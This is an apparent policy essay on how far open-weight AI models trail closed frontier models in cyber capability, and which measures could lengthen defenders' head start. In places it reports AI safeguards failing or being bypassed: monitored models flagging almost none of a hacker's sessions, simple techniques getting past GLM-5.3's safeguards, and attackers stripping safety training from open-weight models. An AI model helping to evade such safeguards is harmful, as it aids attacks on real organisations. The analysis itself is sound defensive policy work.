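The opposing view is that some capabilities are too dangerous to let spread at all. Toner cites Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang for the clearest statement of it. They want governments to track advanced chips, and they want developers to protect model weights from theft and build safeguards into their models. The argument is that plenty of people would attempt a massive attack, defences aren't ready, and a single success could kill thousands or millions. Toner accepts all of this but argues that strict, indefinite nonproliferation isn't the answer, because it would require ever more intrusive surveillance and would still fail.

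The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* adds that even nuclear nonproliferation was enormously expensive. It took an international agency, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. It was enforceable partly because weapons depend on enriched uranium. Training a frontier model similarly depends on advanced chips, but copying a file that is already public does not.

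Prevention looks more attractive where adaptation is slow. A software company can patch millions of machines overnight, but nobody can do that for immune systems. Toner's suggestions for biology, such as a universal flu vaccine and stockpiles of protective equipment, could take years. A six-month buffer therefore helps much more in cybersecurity than in biology. Toner also doubts that her strategy would be enough if several new threats arrived within a few years, and she doesn't offer it as an answer to AI systems that escape human control.

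### What five months bought in cybersecurity

Mythos Preview is the best test so far of how a buffer works in practice. Anthropic gave the model to selected defenders on 7 April 2026, and Fasano and colleagues report that the defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Zhipu released the weights of GLM-5.3 in late August. If GLM-5.3 really is comparable to Mythos Preview, the defenders had about 20 weeks before a model of similar capability was openly available.

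After defenders find a flaw, somebody has to confirm it, write a repair and test it, and then users have to install the update. Suppose defenders find 10,000 flaws at once and programmers repair 1,500 a month. After five months 2,500 are left, and two more months would clear them. If programmers repair only 500 a month, 7,500 are left after five months and 4,000 after a year. A slightly longer lag would solve the problem at the faster rate, but at the slower rate defenders mostly need more people to do repairs.

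Fixing flaws also carries a risk, because attackers can study a published fix to learn what was wrong before it reaches users' machines. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes this delay, known as the patch gap. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 could do so cheaply in Epoch AI's tests. A program that finds thousands of flaws therefore gives attackers thousands of fixes to study, so getting updates to users quickly matters as much as writing them.

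OpenAI has copied Anthropic's approach. It offers GPT-6 Cyber only to vetted defenders, including security teams at Mozilla, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks, according to *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* (O'Shei, 2026). O'Shei, who teaches software development, supports giving defenders a head start but objects to which defenders get it. Large companies depend on open-source software whose independent maintainers have no corporate security budget. Those maintainers have to cope with automated vulnerability discovery without access to the best tools.

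The security researcher Joshua Saxe would go much further. In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026), he argues that companies should offer their best cyber capabilities widely, while monitoring use and responding quickly to abuse. He reasons that defenders outnumber attackers, have far more chips, and can check their own software before releasing it. He expects attackers to avoid closed models, where dedicated teams watch for them.

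Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, describes a hacker of modest skill who used two monitored models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, to break into at least 14 companies. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Uren attributes this to the difficulty of telling legitimate security testing from criminal hacking without knowing the user's intent. Wide access with monitoring therefore works only if the monitoring improves. Limiting access to vetted defenders avoids the problem by checking the person instead of the request.

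Giving selected companies early access to a model barely changes how long followers take to reproduce it, except to the extent that being unable to distil the model slows them down, but it allows better use of that time. The drawbacks are the work of vetting and the advantage gained by the companies the developer picks.

### Has the feared harm arrived?

The value of a buffer depends on what happens when it ends. In April the podcast host Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if Mythos reached criminals or hostile states. Lambert disagreed in October, more than a month after Zhipu published GLM-5.3. He saw little public evidence that much had changed, and he thought the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos itself had leaked in April. He expected attacks to speed up but not to become a different kind of threat.

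A wave of vulnerability disclosures followed within weeks. Lambert largely kept to his view but admitted he was nervous about it. He points out that a working exploit is one of several steps in an attack. For example, the attacker still has to get a victim to the right website. He also takes reports of overstretched emergency security teams as a sign that the system is working.

The calm after August is a poor test of what a leak in April would have done, because by August defenders had been repairing software for nearly five months. That head start may explain why so little happened. Attackers may also take longer than a month to adopt a new tool.

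The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party regard attacks in South Korea as a warning. Hackers breached several large banks and other financial institutions there in late September and early October. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese open-source tool running on a DeepSeek model. This shows that attackers already use open-weight models in serious attacks, but not that the attack would have failed with an older model.

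### Chip export controls

In the compute model, halving followers' compute adds about three months to the lag, which would double the current lag on a broad index. Loosening controls enough to double followers' compute would shorten the lag by about three months. Either effect would build up slowly, because Chinese developers keep using the chips they have.

Toner thinks such controls are useless for stopping somebody with eight chips in a basement, but much more realistic as a way to limit how many developers can build the enormous clusters that frontier training needs. The controls are therefore suited to limiting who can train frontier models, and they can slow the spread of a fixed capability only by delaying its first open-weight version.

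Enforcement is a weak point of chip controls. In July the White House accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The controls also cost American chip makers sales. Support among AI developers has weakened too. Congressional aides and lobbyists told Politico that OpenAI had stopped pushing for the controls (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI goes quiet on China chip controls, in a win for Nvidia*).

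### Limits on distillation and checks on customers

Anthropic has tightened its defences against distillation since its September accusations. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) describes two of the changes. Customers can no longer freely edit the history of a conversation, which makes it harder to extract the model's reasoning. Anthropic also separates its models from one another more strictly.

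Even if such measures halved the time followers save by copying, they would add only about three months to the lag, and probably less, because followers can also train on the outputs of open-weight models. But the measures impose little burden. Most of it falls on the company that wants the protection, and few honest customers need to rewrite a model's side of a conversation.

Checking who the customers are is more burdensome. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that when the government restricted foreigners' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, Anthropic shut both off for everyone because it couldn't verify every user's nationality in real time. An AI company could build such checks in advance, as banks do, but it would have to collect identity documents from millions of people, and a determined distiller could still recruit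 customers who pass.

The federal government had issued no comprehensive policy on distillation by October, according to Zhou. The House chairmen want penalties for distillation, while Chinese regulators defend it.

### Testing and weakening models before release

A developer that plans to publish weights can test the model first and try to leave out its most dangerous skills. Two Chinese companies did some of this in 2026.

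Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its safeguards, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported. Meanwhile, it worked with vetted security partners. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary barrier with OpenAI and Anthropic's permanent requirement that organisations register to use the most capable models for security work. The delay lengthened the defenders' 20 weeks by about a tenth, with almost no disadvantage to Zhipu. The safeguards achieved less, since simple techniques usually got round them in Anthropic's tests.

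Moonshot tried to weaken Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to carry out cyberattacks by removing related material from its training. It tested both this model and a version trained without those cuts, using its own test of exploiting real software flaws.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

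The released model fails on 19% of tasks, twice the uncut version's 9.5%, but it is still far better than K3. Moonshot's cuts reduced the improvement in score from 57 points to 48, or by about a sixth.

A likely reason is that much of the skill comes from general programming ability. O'Shei observes that finding a flaw takes the same reasoning as exploiting it. Moonshot probably could not have removed more of the skill without making K3.1 Pro a worse programmer, which would have hurt defenders who use the model as much as attackers. Bernardi and colleagues call this kind of restriction a blunt instrument for the same reason.

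One company's restraint also achieves little if its rivals don't join in. Anybody who found K3.1 Pro too weak could download DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which scored higher. And attackers can restore a skill that a developer leaves out. Saxe points out that they can remove an open-weight model's safety training and then fine-tune it for attacks. This takes more work if the developer has removed knowledge than if it has only taught the model to refuse, because the attackers have to find examples and pay for the training.

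In August the White House planned a voluntary review of advanced models before release. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that the review would leave out open models, and the Chinese news site Guancha, citing Bloomberg, reports that this includes Chinese ones. This leaves a gap in American policy, because the review would catch a dangerous capability when a closed developer first reaches it but miss the release that makes it available to everyone.

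CAISI tests leading Chinese open-weight models after they are released. It found that GLM-5.2 had cyber abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6 and that its safeguards allowed it to help develop exploits. Defenders can learn of the risk from such a result, but by then nobody can withdraw the model.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory government review of both open and closed models. According to Guancha, nearly the whole American technology industry, including Nvidia, opposed him. Sean Cairncross, the US National Cyber Director, argued that a regulatory regime would be out of date within 48 hours of approval. A mandatory US review would also constrain Amazon much more than Zhipu, which could publish from China without US approval. The US would need China to adopt a similar rule, or would have to rely on Chinese companies to keep testing voluntarily.

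### Keeping Chinese models out

The US government has debated a ban but has so far decided against it. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that a panel of government agencies approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, which restricts American companies' dealings with listed firms. The administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that by July, officials were considering procurement restrictions and security warnings that would discourage companies from using Chinese models without prohibiting it.

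The two House committees argued for tougher limits on 20 November. Their chairmen compare Chinese models with network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Congress was warned about that equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen expect models to be harder to remove, because people can adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin.

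*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists several of twelve recommendations. The government would bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Products would come with a list of the AI models they contain, and the United States would fund its own open-weight effort.

None of this would change the lag much. Moonshot can train its next model whether or not Americans use the last one. Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees that they had paid Chinese developers nothing, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), so a ban wouldn't cut those developers' income from either company. Criminals would ignore a ban, and it wouldn't have protected the banks in South Korea.

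The costs are easier to see. DoorDash estimates that replacing one Chinese model in a larger system could take six months. Airbnb uses customised Alibaba models in a service that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day. Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026) quotes Chinese industry experts who call the scrutiny politically driven and predict higher costs for American companies and consumers. The newspaper presents one side's view, but the House chairmen concede that American developers offer nothing competitive at the same price.

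Limits on which models sensitive systems can use are easier to defend than a general ban. A power company may reasonably refuse a model whose behaviour it can't fully test, regardless of the model's age. The committees acknowledge that running the model on American servers removes much of the risk that data will go to China, but this doesn't remove the risk of hidden faults.

The chairmen also reject the assumption that Chinese models stay safely six months behind in cybersecurity. They rely on Anthropic's comparison of GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, which implies a gap of about five months. The difference between five and six months hardly matters for planning.

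### What restrictions on open models would give up

These restrictions have to be weighed against the benefits of open models. AISI uses open models in its safety research, some of which requires access to the weights. Organisations with confidential data can run an open-weight model without sending anything to its developer, and they can count on keeping access to it. Anthropic's customers lost access to Fable 5 in June because of a single government letter, but nobody could have cut off people running K3 on their own machines that way.

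The same permanence worries AISI because it also makes the risk of misuse permanent. Whether permanence is a benefit depends on what the model can do and who is using it.

Open models also put pressure on prices. On cybersecurity tasks that both models solved reliably, AISI puts the cost per task at $6.12 for GLM-5.2 and $15.17 for Opus 4.6, based on the developers' advertised prices. The lower price lets both small security teams and criminal gangs check more code for the same money.

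If only two or three companies have the strongest models, they and their governments decide what everyone else may do with AI. Bernardi and colleagues count wider decision-making, less market concentration and more outside scrutiny among the benefits of open release. They weigh these against harms that have already happened, including sexual deepfakes and AI-generated images of child abuse. Saxe thinks American laboratories should release more open-weight models, because leaving that market to others is itself risky.

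Guancha reports that 25 companies and organisations, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta, signed a letter urging governments not to restrict open-weight models too early. Google, xAI and Anthropic didn't sign. There are commercial interests on both sides, since Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs open-weight models and Anthropic sells access to closed ones.

The benefits of releasing weights probably outweigh the risks for most models, because the abilities they add aren't very dangerous. The hard cases are the few releases that would give everyone a new and dangerous ability. Delaying those releases briefly and testing the models properly would preserve nearly all the benefits, since the weights would still be released.

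### Laws that apply only to large developers

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers, it will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The revenue threshold exempts start-ups, and it made sense when only rich companies could build dangerous models.

The law's revenue threshold works less well when followers are a few months behind. Zhipu made the open-weight model that comes closest to Mythos Preview, yet its 2025 revenue was $106 million, about a fifth of the threshold. The law would still cover large companies that release weights, such as Amazon. It therefore covers the companies where new capabilities usually appear first, but may miss the companies that make those capabilities public.

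Lawmakers could instead use a capability threshold, so that any model scoring above a certain level in cyber tests has to meet the same duties. Bernardi and colleagues warn that as training gets cheaper, a fixed threshold would cover ever smaller developers and perhaps, one day, individuals, which would be impractical and undesirable. A threshold might therefore work for the first year or two after a capability appears, but lawmakers would then have to let it lapse.

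These laws hardly affect the lag and are mainly useful for early warning. If a leading developer reports a serious incident within three days, defenders can start preparing while the capability is still scarce.

### Slowing the frontier

The last option is for the leading developers to slow down. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimated that Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks in pretraining its next model would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The effect is probably so small partly because Anthropic continues smaller-scale research and its rivals keep training.

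A longer pause by all the leading companies would have a larger effect, but how it affected defenders would depend on the followers. Suppose that, without a pause, a dangerous ability would reach the best closed models in June and open-weight models in September, and that the leaders all pause for two months.

| How followers respond | Closed models | Open-weight models | Time between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
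| No pause | June | September | 3 months |
| They depend on copying the leaders | August | November | 3 months |
| They progress on their own | August | September | 1 month |

In the second row, everyone gains two months. In the third, the ability becomes public on the same day as before, but by then defenders have had the best models for one month instead of three. The evidence on distillation suggests that the real outcome is between these two cases, since followers copy a good deal but also do much of the work themselves.

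A shorter lag isn't always bad news. A pause that helped everyone could still make open-weight models look closer to the frontier while it lasted. Safety depends on when a dangerous ability becomes public and how long defenders have known about it by then.

The longer companies pause, the more revenue they lose, the longer their customers wait for better models, and the more time followers have to catch up. Amodei puts the American lead at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases, which limits how long American companies could pause on their own before a Chinese model took the lead. A pause of more than a few months would need an agreement that includes Chinese developers and a way to check that they comply.

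### Which policies suit which lag

The current lag is under six months on broad tests and slightly over six in cybersecurity, but much larger base models could lengthen it, and AI-assisted research could move it either way. Governments can't wait to find out how the lag will change, but the policies marked "yes" in the table are worth adopting however long it turns out to be. The value of the others depends on the length of the lag or on cooperation that nobody has yet secured.

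| Policy | Lag under 6 months | Lag of 6–18 months | Longer lag | Sensible in all three? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster security repairs and updates | Urgent, since attackers may catch up before users update | Time to reach slower organisations | Time to replace old equipment | Yes |
| Early access for defenders | Has to start at once and include small open-source projects | Can widen in stages | Still useful, but long restrictions shut out more honest users | Yes |
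| Government tests of leading open and closed models | Show defenders what to expect within months | Show which threats to prepare for first | Show whether the lag is shrinking | Yes |
| A few weeks of testing before weights come out | Adds a noticeable share to the buffer | Adds less, but costs little | The same | Yes |
| Blocking fraudulent accounts and mass copying | Adds months at most, since open teachers are nearly as good | Does more, since open teachers are older | The same | Yes |
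| Limits on Chinese models in sensitive systems | Guard against hidden faults, without changing the lag | The same | The same | Yes, where the model can't be fully tested |
| Removing dangerous skills from open models | Achieves little unless rivals do it too | Worth more if most developers join | Less urgent | No, it depends on rivals |
| Chip export controls | Could double a three-month lag, but slowly | Help keep a useful gap | Harder to justify the lost sales | No |
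| Identity checks on all customers | Heavy cost for a few weeks or months | May suit the most dangerous abilities | The same | No |
| General ban on Chinese open-weight models | Expensive for users and no obstacle to attackers | The same | The same | No, in none of them |
| Laws with revenue thresholds | Soon miss the developers that matter | Cover the leaders while only they have the capability | Work best | No, unless other rules cover followers |
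| Slowing the frontier | Followers may draw level within months | Room for a short pause | Room for a longer one | No, unless followers take part |
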